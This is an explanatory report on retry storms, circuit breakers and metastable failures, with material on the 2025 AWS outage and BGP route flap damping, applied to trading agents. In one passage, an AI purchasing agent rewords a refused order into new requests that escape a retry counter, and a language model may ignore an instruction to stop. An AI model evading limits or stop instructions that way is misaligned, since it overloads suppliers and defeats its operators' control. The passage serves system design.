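If a retailer makes ten stock checks a second and its supplier is down for ten minutes, the breaker refuses about 6,000 checks. Dropping them does little harm if the customers were only browsing. If the retailer queues them instead, they reach the supplier on top of its normal traffic when it recovers. A supplier that can answer 12 checks a second has only two a second to spare, so clearing the queue takes 50 minutes, and most of the customers will have left by then. Orders are more worth queueing than stock checks,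 but each should carry an expiry time, after which the supplier ignores the order and the retailer tells the customer that it has expired.

### Retries multiply from firm to firm

Retrying works well after a brief fault. But overload often triggers retries, as Brooker points out, and the extra traffic makes the overload worse.

The effect grows when firms depend on one another in a chain. Suppose a customer's agent calls a retailer's agent, which calls a distributor's agent, which calls a manufacturer's agent. Each caller makes up to four attempts. If the manufacturer's agent fails every time, one purchase produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to it. If it fails only some of the time, and the failures are independent, the average is much lower:

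| Share of calls that fail | Average calls to the manufacturer per purchase |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 100% | 64 |

The multiplication is therefore easy to miss in a test with mild faults, and it is greatest when the manufacturer is least able to handle it. The three calling firms may not notice it either, because each makes only four attempts per request.

Within one company, engineers can agree that only one layer will retry. Between firms, the distributor's agent can return an error stating that it has already tried four times. If the retailer's and customer's agents then don't retry, the manufacturer receives four calls instead of 64.

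### Overloads that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after the event that started it has ended. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* for a pattern they had seen while operating large systems. They say these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers, which deals with 90 per cent of requests, so the service can now take 3,000 a second. A failure can then develop in three stages:

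1. **Trigger.** The cache restarts empty, and all 3,000 requests a second go to the database.
2. **Amplification.** The database slows down, requests time out, and clients send them again.
3. **Persistence.** The cache is running again, but it refills only from successful database requests, and there are almost none. The service stays down even though every part of it works.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 probable metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers had to reduce the system's load to end the failure. These proportions are rough, because companies choose which incidents to publish and some reports lacked detail. The incidents came from ordinary cloud and web services, not from agents trading with one another.

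A system can't get stuck in this way if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. If clients retry at most twice, they can triple the load, so a service that handles 300 requests a second is safe below 100. The manufacturer in the chain above would need capacity of more than 64 times its normal load. Few firms would pay for that, and limiting the amplification is usually cheaper. Huang and colleagues note that operators routinely run systems above the safe level because it is more efficient.

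### Why the server stays stuck

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Its clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned it to 9.5, but the queue had still not emptied ten minutes later.

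With 100 requests in the queue, a new one waits about ten seconds, a second longer than the client allows. The client then sends another copy while the first is still in the queue. Eventually the server spends most of its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Without retries, the same queue would shrink by 0.5 requests a second and empty in a little over three minutes.

When the researchers held new arrivals to 8 a second after the surge, the server recovered quickly. In their model, it was prone to getting stuck only when about 9 to 10.5 requests arrived each second. At lower rates it recovered without help, and at higher rates it was simply overloaded. A modest cut in traffic can therefore be enough for the server to recover, if someone can make all the clients send less.

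Alvaro and colleagues also proved that their model always recovers eventually, but recovery can take far too long to be useful. In a second example, based on an industrial service, requests pass through two servers in turn. The second server can handle 2.8 requests per second but only 0.5 arrive, so it normally uses less than a fifth of its capacity. The model still takes about 10 million seconds, or 116 days, to settle into its long-run pattern. The researchers treat this as a sign that it can get stuck, which means that ample spare capacity alone is not enough protection.

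*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to parts that each react sensibly but make matters worse for one another. For example, if a client retries when it gets no answer and a server works through its queue in order, the server can stay busy with old requests. The researchers proved that a metastable failure, as they define it, requires a cycle of parts that can each push the next one away from normal operation. Such a cycle doesn't always cause a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the parts act.

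This suggests remedies that don't involve turning customers away. Clients can wait longer after each failed attempt, so that retries become rare enough for the server to catch up. The server can also keep retries in a separate queue and answer new requests first. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer the separate queue because it avoids the longer waits.

An automatic defence can be part of the cycle. Farahbakhsh and colleagues analysed an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped sending its regular "heartbeat" signal, the program put it to sleep and woke a spare. After several servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed heartbeats too. The program put these working servers to sleep immediately, but the spares took longer to wake, leaving too few active servers to carry the load. The number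 of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The researchers designed a replacement that delays each sleep command until the spares have had time to start. They proved that it always recovers, under simplifying assumptions about how servers become overloaded. A firm replacing a slow supplier could likewise keep sending it some work until the substitute is ready.

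### Breakers and retry budgets

A circuit breaker can end a retry storm by blocking both retries and new requests. If all the clients in the first simulation by Alvaro and colleagues paused completely, the server would clear its queue of 100 requests in about ten seconds.

A milder breaker blocks only retries. In Brooker's (2022) simulations, such breakers kept the benefit of retries when few calls failed. When failures rose above the breakers' threshold, the load fell to what it would be if clients never retried. A false trip does little harm, because first attempts still go through. But this kind of breaker can't protect a firm from a counterparty that is sending harmful answers.

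A retry budget limits retries across all of a client's requests, not just for each one. One version works like a token bucket that refills only when calls succeed:

```
budget = 10
when a call succeeds: budget = min(10, budget + 0.1)
when a call fails:
    if budget >= 1: budget = budget - 1; try again
    else: report the failure
```

The client can normally retry about one call for every ten that succeed. If every call starts to fail, it makes ten retries in total and then stops retrying until the service recovers.

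A simpler budget might allow retries equal to 10 per cent of first attempts. In the chain of three callers, that would multiply the load by at most 1.1³, or about 1.33, instead of 64. But even an extra 10 per cent can be too much for a service near its limit. The simulated server that receives 9.5 requests a second would receive 10.45, slightly more than it can handle. Refilling the budget only after successes avoids this, because a service that answers no requests soon receives no retries.

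Retry budgets protect a supplier less well when it has many occasional customers. If 1,000 firms each start with ten retry tokens, a failing supplier could still receive 10,000 retries. The supplier therefore also needs its own rate limit. If each request includes how long the sender will wait, the supplier can also discard requests that have expired.

### Sending the work elsewhere

A substitute can take the refused work only if it has room. If N equal suppliers each use a share u of their capacity, and customers cut off k of them and divide the work evenly among the rest, the load on each remaining supplier is:

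```
new load = u × N / (N - k)
```

Ten suppliers at 75 per cent of capacity can absorb two cuts but not three. The table also gives the average response time as a multiple of the time one request takes to process. These averages apply when requests arrive at random and processing times vary.

| Suppliers cut off | Load on each remaining supplier | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 4 times |
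| 1 | 83% | 6 times |
| 2 | 94% | 16 times |
| 3 | 107% | Keeps growing |

After two suppliers have been cut off, the remaining ones take four times as long to respond as they did at first. A breaker that treats slow responses as failures could then cut off a third, healthy supplier, which would push the rest over their limit.

Cutting off a supplier also removes whatever capacity it still has. Suppose three of the ten suppliers have a fault that halves what they can do. Together, the ten can still do the work of 8.5 healthy suppliers, and demand is enough to fully occupy 7.5. If customers send less work to the faulty three, every supplier can run at about 88 per cent of its capacity. If they cut off all three, the other seven must run at 107 per cent. When a fault only slows suppliers down, reducing their traffic is therefore better than stopping it. This does not apply to a supplier that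 sends false data or may be under an attacker's control, because even a little traffic from it can do harm.

The formula assumes that customers divide the work evenly, but they may all have the same second choice. If one of the ten suppliers fails and all its customers go to the same substitute, that firm has to handle 150 per cent of its capacity while the other eight stay at 75 per cent. A customer may have a contract with a backup supplier, but the backup may have promised the same spare capacity to several firms.

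### How health checks removed working servers

An outage at AWS in October 2025 included both an overload that outlasted its cause and an automatic defence that took working machines out of service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the Northern Virginia region. Two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other and left the database service DynamoDB with an empty address record, so other systems could no longer find it. Engineers restored its addresses by 2:25 a.m.

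Customers still had trouble starting new virtual servers. A management program needs a current lease on each physical machine before it can start a virtual server there, and leases had been expiring during the outage. The program now had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued more attempts. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program. The restarts cleared its queues, and it had all its leases by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database addresses were restored.

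The delayed work then caused a problem elsewhere. New virtual servers were starting without their network settings because the system that distributes those settings had a large backlog. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before the settings arrived, and the checks failed even where the servers and the load balancers that spread traffic among them were healthy. The checking system removed them, then put them back when the next check succeeded.

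This repeated switching overloaded the checking system as well. Its checks ran late, so traffic was automatically moved away from entire groups of data centres. Some applications then had too little capacity, and their users got connection errors. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic moves. The healthy machines returned to service, and the errors stopped.

AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A firm could put a similar limit on its breakers, such as letting them cut off no more than two of its ten suppliers without a person's approval. Such limits are related to fail-open rules, which let traffic through when too many checks fail at once.

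Another safeguard did not start when it should have. The company's support site could bypass a system that holds account data if that system failed to respond properly. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers instead of errors, so the site accepted them and blocked legitimate customers. A firm that switches to a substitute only after errors or timeouts could have the same problem.

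AWS ran every system involved, so its engineers could turn off the automatic moves for all customers at once. If the breakers of 50 separate firms wrongly cut off the same supplier, each firm would have to find the mistake and correct its own breaker.

### What a refused agent may do next

Ordinary software usually repeats a failed request a fixed number of times, but an agent can also change its plan. Reid and colleagues describe a language-model agent as working in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result, trying different strategies along the way. That flexibility is part of an agent's value, but it makes retries harder to count.

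Suppose a purchasing agent needs 40 chairs and the supplier refuses the order for lack of capacity. The agent asks for two lots of 20, then asks the supplier's sales agent for an exception, then requests quotes from five other vendors. It has now sent nine requests for one purchase, but a retry counter that only counts identical messages would record no retries. The amount of extra traffic would depend on the agent and its instructions, so the figure of nine is an illustration, not an estimate.

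An agent that learns only that its request failed has good reason to reword it and try again. The purchasing firm can limit these retries by giving each task a number and capping the total requests that carry it, whatever their wording. The software around the agent should enforce the cap, because a language model may ignore an instruction to stop. The supplier can help by giving the reason for a refusal in fixed fields. If the supplier replies that its whole firm has no capacity before 2 p.m., the agent can wait or go elsewhere.

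As with trial orders, an order that gets no answer may still have gone through, so the agent should cancel it or confirm that it failed before ordering from a substitute.

Agents that reserve stock from several suppliers at once can also make demand look higher than it is. If 100 agents each need 40 chairs and reserve 40 from each of three suppliers, they tie up 12,000 chairs to buy 4,000. Other buyers then find the suppliers sold out and search more widely. Suppliers can limit this by requiring deposits or keeping reservations short.

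AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, a guide for companies that build agents, recommends automatic cutoffs for every external service and a planned fallback for each thing an agent does. If a tool fails, the agent should try an equivalent one, then offer a reduced service, and finally pass the task to a person. The guide also advises telling users when quality has fallen, and warns that recovery methods that work separately can fail when combined. For example, if many firms' agents switch to the same backup model when their usual one fails, they may overload it. The guide reports no tests of how well these measures work.

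### When buyers move together

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market, such as insurance or retail energy, with a few large sellers and agents buying for many consumers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. The seller then raises its price because demand has surged. The agents move to the next cheapest seller, which raises its price too, and the cycle continues. The agents in this scenario respond to prices, not to refusals or tripped breakers, but refusals could also make them move together.

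Suppose there are 12,000 buyers' agents and three sellers, which can each serve 5,000 agents, or 15,000 in total. All the agents prefer the same seller. If it has no rate limit, the rush may overload it so badly that it serves nobody. The buyers' breakers then trip, and all 12,000 agents move to the second seller and then to the third, overloading each in the same way, so no buyer is served.

With a rate limit, the first seller serves 5,000 agents and refuses 7,000. The second serves 5,000 of those, and the third serves the last 2,000. The agents send 21,000 requests instead of 12,000, but every buyer gets served. This works only if refusing a request takes very little of a seller's capacity. A seller can set such a limit without coordinating with anyone.

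Reid and colleagues propose controls that a marketplace or other shared body would have to run. One is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, which gives sellers and regulators time to respond. But if the delay is the same for every agent, they may still all arrive together later. A second control is to monitor how many agents are switching across marketplaces, and to slow or pause trading when too many move at once.

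A buyer's agent can also choose at random among sellers whose offers are close enough. If all 12,000 did so, each seller would receive about 4,000 requests, or 80 per cent of its capacity. But if one of the three sellers failed, the other two would each receive 6,000 requests and could serve only 5,000. Two thousand buyers would then have to wait, and their agents would need instructions about which purchases can be postponed.

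## How one network's cut sets off another's: the record of internet routing

When a seller fails and buyers' agents move to its rivals, firms further along the chain see only that offers change, disappear and come back. A breaker that counts such changes as signs of trouble may cut off a firm that is reacting to a fault elsewhere. The result can be a secondary trip, a cut set off by the effects of another firm's cut and not by the original fault. Internet routing has a long record of this problem because network operators have been cutting off one another's unstable routes since the mid-1990s.

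### Why routing is a close precedent

The internet is made up of separately owned networks, and nobody manages the whole. NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2026) counted 78,759 networks on 22 June 2026. APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) points out that a network needs no permission to join and doesn't have to show that it is competent.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour adds its own number to the announcement and passes it on, so every route lists the networks it runs through. When a link fails, the network beside it withdraws the route, and its neighbours either choose another path or withdraw the route too. Each network decides for itself which routes to accept and prefer.

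In the early 1990s, many links at the edge of the internet ran over copper lines that repeatedly failed and came back, which operators call flapping. Each flap could send messages to routers across the internet. Some routers couldn't keep up and crashed, which produced more messages. Engineers developed route flap damping in 1993 to stop this cascade. It lets a network ignore a neighbour's unstable route for a while, under its own rule and without anyone's permission. The network can base this decision only on the messages that cross its boundary, as a firm must when it judges another firm's agents.

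### How damping works

A router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. Changes to the route add to the score, and the score halves every 15 minutes. With the default settings of the router maker Cisco, the rule is:

```
when a neighbour withdraws the route: penalty = penalty + 1000
when a neighbour changes the route:   penalty = penalty + 500
at all times: penalty halves every 15 minutes
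if penalty > 2000: suppress the route
if the route is suppressed and penalty < 750: use it again
```

The settings correspond closely to those of a circuit breaker. The table uses the defaults that *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) lists for Cisco and its competitor Juniper.

| Damping setting | Cisco | Juniper | Nearest breaker setting |
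|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a withdrawal | 1,000 | 1,000 | One failure |
| Penalty for a changed route | 500 | 500 | Half a failure |
| Penalty for announcing a withdrawn route again | 0 | 1,000 | None (breakers count recovery as a success) |
| Half-life | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Window |
| Suppression threshold | 2,000 | 3,000 | Failure threshold |
| Reuse threshold | 750 | 750 | Waiting time |
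| Longest suppression | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | Upper limit on the waiting time |

The waiting time depends on how high the penalty has risen:

```
minutes until reuse = 15 × log2(penalty / 750)
```

A penalty of 2,000 takes 21 minutes to fall to 750, one of 3,000 takes 30 minutes, and one of 12,000 takes an hour.

Damping differs from an ordinary breaker in two ways. It has no half-open state, so a route returns without a trial once its penalty has decayed. The router also keeps counting changes while the route is suppressed, so new messages can lengthen the wait.

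### One withdrawal, four messages

Mao and colleagues showed how damping can cut off a working route. In their example, networks 1 to 5 connect to one another, and network 1 provides the only link to a destination. Another network, X, connects only to network 5. At first, networks 2 to 5 use their direct connections to network 1.

The link to the destination then fails briefly, and network 1 withdraws the route. Network 5 still has older announcements from networks 2, 3 and 4, each offering a path through network 1. None of those paths works any more, but network 5 doesn't know that yet. It switches to the path through network 2 and tells X. Meanwhile, the other networks are doing the same, and each new message rules out some paths and suggests longer ones. A standard timer makes network 5 wait 30 seconds between announcements, so X sees only some of the changes:

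| Time | Message from network 5 to X | X's penalty for the route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | New path through 2 and 1 | 500 |
| 30 seconds | New path through 2, 3 and 1 | 989 |
| 60 seconds | New path through 3, 4, 2 and 1 | 1,466 |
| Just after 60 seconds | Route withdrawn | 2,466 |

The penalty is now above Cisco's threshold, so X ignores the route when network 1 announces it again. X has no other way to reach the destination, and Mao and colleagues put the outage at 15 minutes or more. By the formula above, the penalty takes about 26 minutes to fall far enough for X to accept the route again. Juniper's higher threshold doesn't help, because its routers add another 1,000 to the penalty when the route comes back.

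Network 5 did nothing wrong, so this is a false trip. It is also close to a secondary trip, because the messages that raised X's penalty came from other networks' rerouting. BGP can't safely require network 5 to discard every path through network 1 as soon as network 1 withdraws the route. Network 1 may have withdrawn only its direct offer to network 5, for commercial reasons, while still serving network 2.

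In simulations with up to 20 fully connected networks, damping could leave a network attached from outside without its route for up to an hour after one withdrawal and one announcement. Without damping, the route returned within 30 seconds. Networks connected directly to network 1 always kept a usable route.

Shortening the timer between announcements from 30 seconds to five made matters worse, because the networks sent more messages during the search. The timer is a kind of rate limit, and a stricter limit on what a network sent protected it from its neighbours' damping. With five networks, an original outage of more than 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) caused no suppression, because the penalties had decayed by the time the route returned, so damping did harm mainly after faults that someone had fixed fairly quickly. An outage shorter than the timer caused no suppression either, because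 the withdrawal and the new announcement merged into one message.

The effect also appeared on the real internet. In a test presented at a 2002 meeting of RIPE, a forum of European network operators, researchers withdrew one route. A distant network sent six messages about it in under two minutes. Under Cisco's settings, those messages would have raised a neighbour's penalty to 3,354, enough to suppress the route for 32 minutes.

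### Timers that reset one another

In simulations reported in *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2005), these false suppressions accounted for only 30 per cent of the delay after a single flap. The rest came from networks that restored the route at different times.

A simulation arranged 100 networks, all using Cisco's default settings, in a grid with 200 links. The route to one destination disappeared once and returned a minute later. Since the network at either end of a link can suppress the route it receives from the other, at most 400 suppressions were possible.

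| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 120 seconds | The networks exchanged several hundred messages and made about 275 suppressions |
| 120 to 1,574 seconds | No messages, but many networks were without their preferred route |
| 1,574 to 5,147 seconds | Networks restored the route in waves, and each wave delayed others |

One flap should not have caused any suppression. Instead, the network took almost 86 minutes to settle.

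The waves arise because a network that restores a route announces it, and neighbours still suppressing the route count the announcement as another change. Suppose network A's timer runs out first. A starts using the route again and announces it to its neighbour B, which is still suppressing it. The announcement raises B's penalty, so B's timer starts again from a higher value. When B restores the route, its announcement may delay C in the same way. Zhang and colleagues call this secondary charging. In one case, a router seven steps from the destination would have restored the route after about 2,000 seconds, but messages from other networks' restorations kept raising its penalty, and it restored the route only after 5,000 seconds.

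These are secondary trips, since one network's suppression and release of a route cause another network to suppress it after it has been working for half an hour or more. Differences between networks' settings can also cause them. If network B's rule is stricter than network A's, A restores the route first, and A's announcement counts against the route at B.

Damping prolonged the effects of brief faults but contained persistent ones, as intended. After five or more flaps, the network nearest the faulty link suppressed the route for longer than any other network did. When the other networks' timers ran out, they had no route to announce, so they sent no messages and didn't reset one another's timers. The delay then matched what the designers had planned.

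All these figures come from simulations in which every network used damping and preferred the shortest path. Real networks also follow commercial rules, such as refusing to carry traffic between two of their suppliers, which leave fewer paths to try. When Zhang and colleagues added that rule to a simulation of 208 networks based on the internet's structure, far fewer networks suppressed the route by mistake, but those that did still waited much longer than the design intended.

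### Naming the root cause

Mao and colleagues proposed that routers should ignore changes that look like a search for alternatives, in which each new path is worse than the last. Zhang and colleagues objected that this misses some searches and does nothing about timers that reset one another. They proposed instead that each message should name the event that caused it. The network beside a link that failed or recovered would attach a notice identifying the link, its new state, and a sequence number. Other networks would copy the notice into every message they sent as a result.

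A router would then keep a list of the notices it had received from each neighbour and raise the penalty only for a new one:

```
when a message arrives with notice N:
    update the route as usual
    if N is not in this neighbour's list:
        add N to the list; raise the penalty
```

In the five-network example, all four messages to X would carry the same notice, "link to the destination down, number 1", so X would raise its penalty only once and accept the route when it returned. In the 100-network simulation, the delays came close to the intended ones, and damping still suppressed routes that flapped persistently. The total number of messages rose slightly because mistaken suppressions no longer blocked some of them.

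The simulation assumed that every network passed the notices on correctly. A network with an unstable link could avoid penalties by reusing an old notice, and one that left notices out would keep them from the networks beyond it. Firms' agents could attach similar notices to cancelled offers, but a supplier may not want to tell its customers which of its own suppliers has failed.

### From common settings to advice against use

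Operators noticed parts of the problem long before anyone explained it. *RIPE Routing-WG Recommendation for coordinated route-flap damping parameters* (Barber, Doran and colleagues, 2000) describes a case in which an engineer moved a customer's connection from one modem to another. This caused one flap, but a neighbouring network's routers counted four and suppressed the customer's route, because the two networks had several connections to each other and news of the flap arrived over each at a different time. In another case, a failed software upgrade restarted a router three times in ten minutes, and some networks suppressed its customers' routes for more than three hours.

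RIPE responded with a common set of rules, first published in 1998. Networks were to wait for at least the fourth flap before suppressing a route, and to suppress it for no more than an hour. They were also to exempt the servers at the top of the internet's naming system, because wrongly cutting those off would affect so many users.

Barber and colleagues gave a practical reason for networks to use the same damping settings. If a distant network damps more strictly than a customer's own provider does, the customer can reach nearby sites but not remote ones. The customer then assumes the fault is far away and doesn't call the provider. After fixing the fault, the provider can clear its own suppression immediately, but it has to ask operators all over the internet to clear theirs.

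The common rules didn't prevent the problem Mao and colleagues found. A single withdrawal could produce four messages, and a router couldn't distinguish them from four flaps. In 2006, RIPE advised operators to turn damping off because it did more harm than good.

By then, networks also had less need of damping. Huston (2007) explains in *Damping BGP* that a busy router could slow the messages from a neighbour until it caught up. The neighbour queued the waiting messages and deleted any that a newer message about the same route had replaced, so an unstable route took up only one place in the queue, however often it changed. This protected the router from overload without cutting off any route. Huston also concluded that most of the message sequences that triggered damping came from BGP's normal search for alternative routes, not from unstable links.

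### What a higher threshold costs

A small number of routes still caused much of the traffic. In one week of measurements in 2010, 3 per cent of routes caused 36 per cent of the messages. On the strength of that study, RIPE revised its advice in 2013 and recommended damping with a much higher threshold:

| Suppression threshold | Share of routes suppressed at some point | Reduction in update messages |
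|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11% |
| 18,000 | 0.32% | 8% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 keeps 40 per cent of the benefit and avoids 85 per cent of the suppressions. Raising it to 12,000 keeps about a quarter of the benefit and avoids more than 95 per cent of the suppressions. The middle column counts all suppressions, not just false trips, because the study didn't establish which suppressed routes were sound.

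*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) turned this into an internet standard. It recommends a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. It draws on the same study but gives lower shares of suppressed routes, such as 1.32 per cent at 6,000 and 0.22 per cent at 12,000. Its figures for the reduction in messages match the study's, and either set of figures supports a higher threshold.

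Under the old settings, raising only the threshold could stop a router from suppressing anything. Suppression could last at most 60 minutes, so the penalty couldn't rise above the value that takes 60 minutes to decay to 750, which is 750 × 2⁴, or 12,000. It would never reach a threshold of 15,000. Similarly, a circuit breaker never trips if its minimum number of calls is set too high.

Pelsser and colleagues also suggest a test mode, in which the router works out which routes it would suppress but keeps using them. This would suit breakers between firms, because a firm could count false trips for a month before letting the breaker cut anyone off. They also warn that an attacker can fake flaps to make other networks suppress a victim's routes. A dishonest firm might similarly get a competitor cut off if it could make the competitor's agent produce errors that other firms' breakers count.

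### Old settings stay in use

The 2014 standard told router makers not to change their defaults, because doing so could break configurations that operators relied on. An operator who turned damping on without adjusting the threshold therefore still got 2,000 or 3,000.

In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure how many networks used route flap damping. They announced and withdrew test routes every few minutes for two hours from seven sites around the world, then stopped. If a route reappeared at a distant observer more than five minutes after the last message, some network along the path had probably suppressed it. They compared many overlapping paths to work out which network it was.

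At least 9.1 per cent of the networks measured in the 2020 study used damping, although many operators thought that hardly anyone still did. Replies from almost 50 operators suggested that about 60 per cent of networks using damping had kept the router makers' outdated default settings. The true share of networks that damp may be higher, because the test could not detect those that damp only their customers' routes or that sit behind another network that damps. No newer count seems to have replaced this one. When someone on an operators' mailing list asked in March 2026 for the source of the 9 per cent figure, Randy Bush (2026), who co-wrote the 2020 paper, pointed to it.

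Some networks were still using the settings that Mao and colleagues had criticised eighteen years earlier. Firms that install a ready-made circuit breaker may be just as slow to change its defaults, particularly if the harm falls on other firms.

### Limits on the number of routes

Operators also use a much simpler cut, the prefix limit, which closes the connection to a neighbour that announces more than a set number of address blocks. It guards against route leaks, in which a network announces thousands of routes by mistake.

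*An Empirical Study of Router Response to Large BGP Routing Table Load* (Chang, Govindan and Heidemann, 2001) shows what can happen without such a limit. In a laboratory test, two neighbours announced 120,000 routes between them to a Cisco router with room for about 130,000, and a third then added 20,000. The router ran out of memory and closed its connections to every neighbour, including one that had announced nothing. It then reconnected to all of them, received the same 140,000 routes and failed again. This could go on until a person stepped in. When the researchers connected several routers in a chain, the failure sometimes spread from one to the next.

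A prefix limit lets a router disconnect a neighbour that sends too many routes and keep its other connections. But on some routers the limit caused a similar cycle, because the router closed the connection, automatically reopened it and received the same excess of routes.

*The Anatomy of a Leak* (Popescu, Premore and Underwood, 2005) reconstructs a large leak on 24 December 2004, during which networks relied on prefix limits. At 09:19:57 UTC, the Turkish network TTnet began announcing more than 106,000 routes to addresses that mostly belonged to others, including Citicorp and MetLife. Telecom Italia had forgotten to set a limit on one of its connections to TTnet, so it accepted all the routes and passed them on. Within 30 seconds, the false routes had spread across the internet. Traffic for tens of thousands of networks was misdirected or lost.

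Telecom Italia's other neighbours did have limits, and these tripped on every connection it had with them. That held back most of the false routes, but closing a connection also removes the sound routes it carries. AS1299, a large network known by its number, had a low limit on its own connection to TTnet and accepted only 1,849 false routes there. It still got another 10,925 through other neighbours, four of which passed on between about 600 and 4,400 each.

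Popescu and colleagues concluded that tight limits help but are not enough. They also advised operators to keep emergency contacts for every neighbour and not to let internal approvals delay reopening a connection that a limit has closed. The leak happened on Christmas Eve, when few staff were at work.

The lack of a limit did more damage in June 2019, when a small company's customer passed a set of false routes to Verizon, which accepted them and spread them widely. Traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and others went to small networks that couldn't carry it. At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15 per cent of its global traffic, according to its own account, which the Internet Society republished. An operator's post, *CloudFlare issues?*, found that Verizon apparently had neither a prefix limit nor adequate filters on the connection where it received the routes.

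Counting routes catches only large leaks. In *Max Prefix Out*, a mailing-list post, Bush notes that the published limits are so approximate that one major network could leak 10,000 routes without reaching its limit. Checking each announcement against a record works better when such a record exists. On 1 May 2025, the American provider Cox announced about 4,650 extra routes by mistake. Many address owners publish signed records of which network may announce their addresses, and all but seven of the extra routes were invalid according to these records. APNIC reports that networks that checked the records dropped the invalid routes and kept Cox's other routes. A firm could likewise check an agent's claim against a signed record, such as a certificate of its spending authority, and refuse a false claim without cutting off the counterparty.

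### Where the comparison with agents holds

The five-network example applies to trade almost unchanged. Suppose a fault makes a manufacturer's agent withdraw its stock for a few minutes. Four distributors' agents look for the same goods from one another, and each revises its delivery date to a retailer two or three times before cancelling. If the retailer's breaker counted revised and cancelled offers, the distributors that searched hardest for a substitute would look the least reliable, and the breaker might trip against a sound distributor and stay open after the manufacturer had recovered.

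Ordinary breakers also delay one another, though less severely. Suppose a distributor's breaker and a retailer's breaker each wait 60 seconds between trials. The manufacturer recovers just after the distributor's trial has failed, so the distributor stays cut off for another minute. If the retailer tries the distributor just before that minute ends, its own trial fails too, and it waits another minute. Each firm in the chain can add up to 60 seconds. If a person must approve every reopening and takes a day, each firm can add a day. But an ordinary breaker restarts its wait only after a failed trial, and it treats a partner's recovery as a reason to reconnect. It therefore avoids the repeated resetting that Zhang and colleagues found, unless its owner also sets it to count changes.

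An unstable route can also escape its record of instability, much as an agent can by returning under a new name. *Announcing BGP troubleshooting work for ISPs*, a post by researchers who studied data from AT&T, reports that over 15 per cent of messages came from persistently flapping routes even though damping was on. The routers kept damping records for each connection, so resetting a connection interfered with its records.

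Other parts of the comparison are weaker. BGP makes a network pass on every change in its preferred route, subject to its policies, which is why one fault produces so many messages. A distributor that changes suppliers needn't tell its customers if the price and date stay the same. Trade between agents may therefore amplify faults much less, but nobody has measured this. Network X also depended on a single neighbour, whereas a retailer can often buy from someone else.

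Agents usually have less information than BGP networks for tracing failures to a shared source. A BGP route lists the networks it passes through, so X could have detected that all its failed paths ended at network 1. An agent's offer doesn't usually show who supplies the stock, so a failure at one manufacturer can look like separate failures at the four distributors that depend on it.

Operators could also abandon damping in 2006 because its main purpose was to reduce the load on routers, and they had found another way to do that. Breakers between firms also guard against fraud, false data and orders that nobody can undo. A firm that turned its breaker off to avoid secondary trips would have to accept losses from those hazards or rely entirely on its exposure caps.

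## When many firms cut off their partners at the same moment

With route flap damping, one network's cut sets off another's. Many firms' breakers can also trip at about the same time without affecting one another, if they all react to a common trigger. This is a single event or signal that reaches them all, such as a cloud outage, a false news report or a faulty update to a fraud detector that many firms have bought.

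Suppose a supplier has 50 customers, and each customer's breaker wrongly cuts the supplier off on 1 per cent of days. If the breakers err independently, the supplier loses one customer about every other day and practically never loses ten at once. If all 50 customers run the same detector on the same data, the supplier loses all of them at once on one day in 100. The average number of cuts is the same in both cases. A customer can't tell from its own records which case it is in, because its breaker errs on one day in 100 in both.

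Each cut may still be sensible on its own. A customer that drops a doubtful supplier for a day loses little as long as the rest of the market keeps working, because it can buy elsewhere and return the next day. But when every customer does this on the same day, together they shut down the market each was relying on.

### How much cutting a network can take

One way to measure fragmentation is to calculate how often an order would get through a fixed chain of firms. If the order has to pass through six links between firms, and breakers wrongly cut each link 5 per cent of the time, its chance of getting through is 0.95⁶, or 73.5 per cent. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance is 94 per cent, and with an error rate of 20 per cent, it is 26 per cent. This assumes that the cuts are independent and that the order can't wait for a link to be restored.

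If the six breakers always tripped together, the order would get through 95 per cent of the time, which looks better. The drawback appears when a firm pays for backup routes. The table gives the chance that every route is cut, if each has six links of its own:

| Routes available | Breakers trip independently | All breakers trip together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 5% |
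| 4 | 0.5% | 5% |

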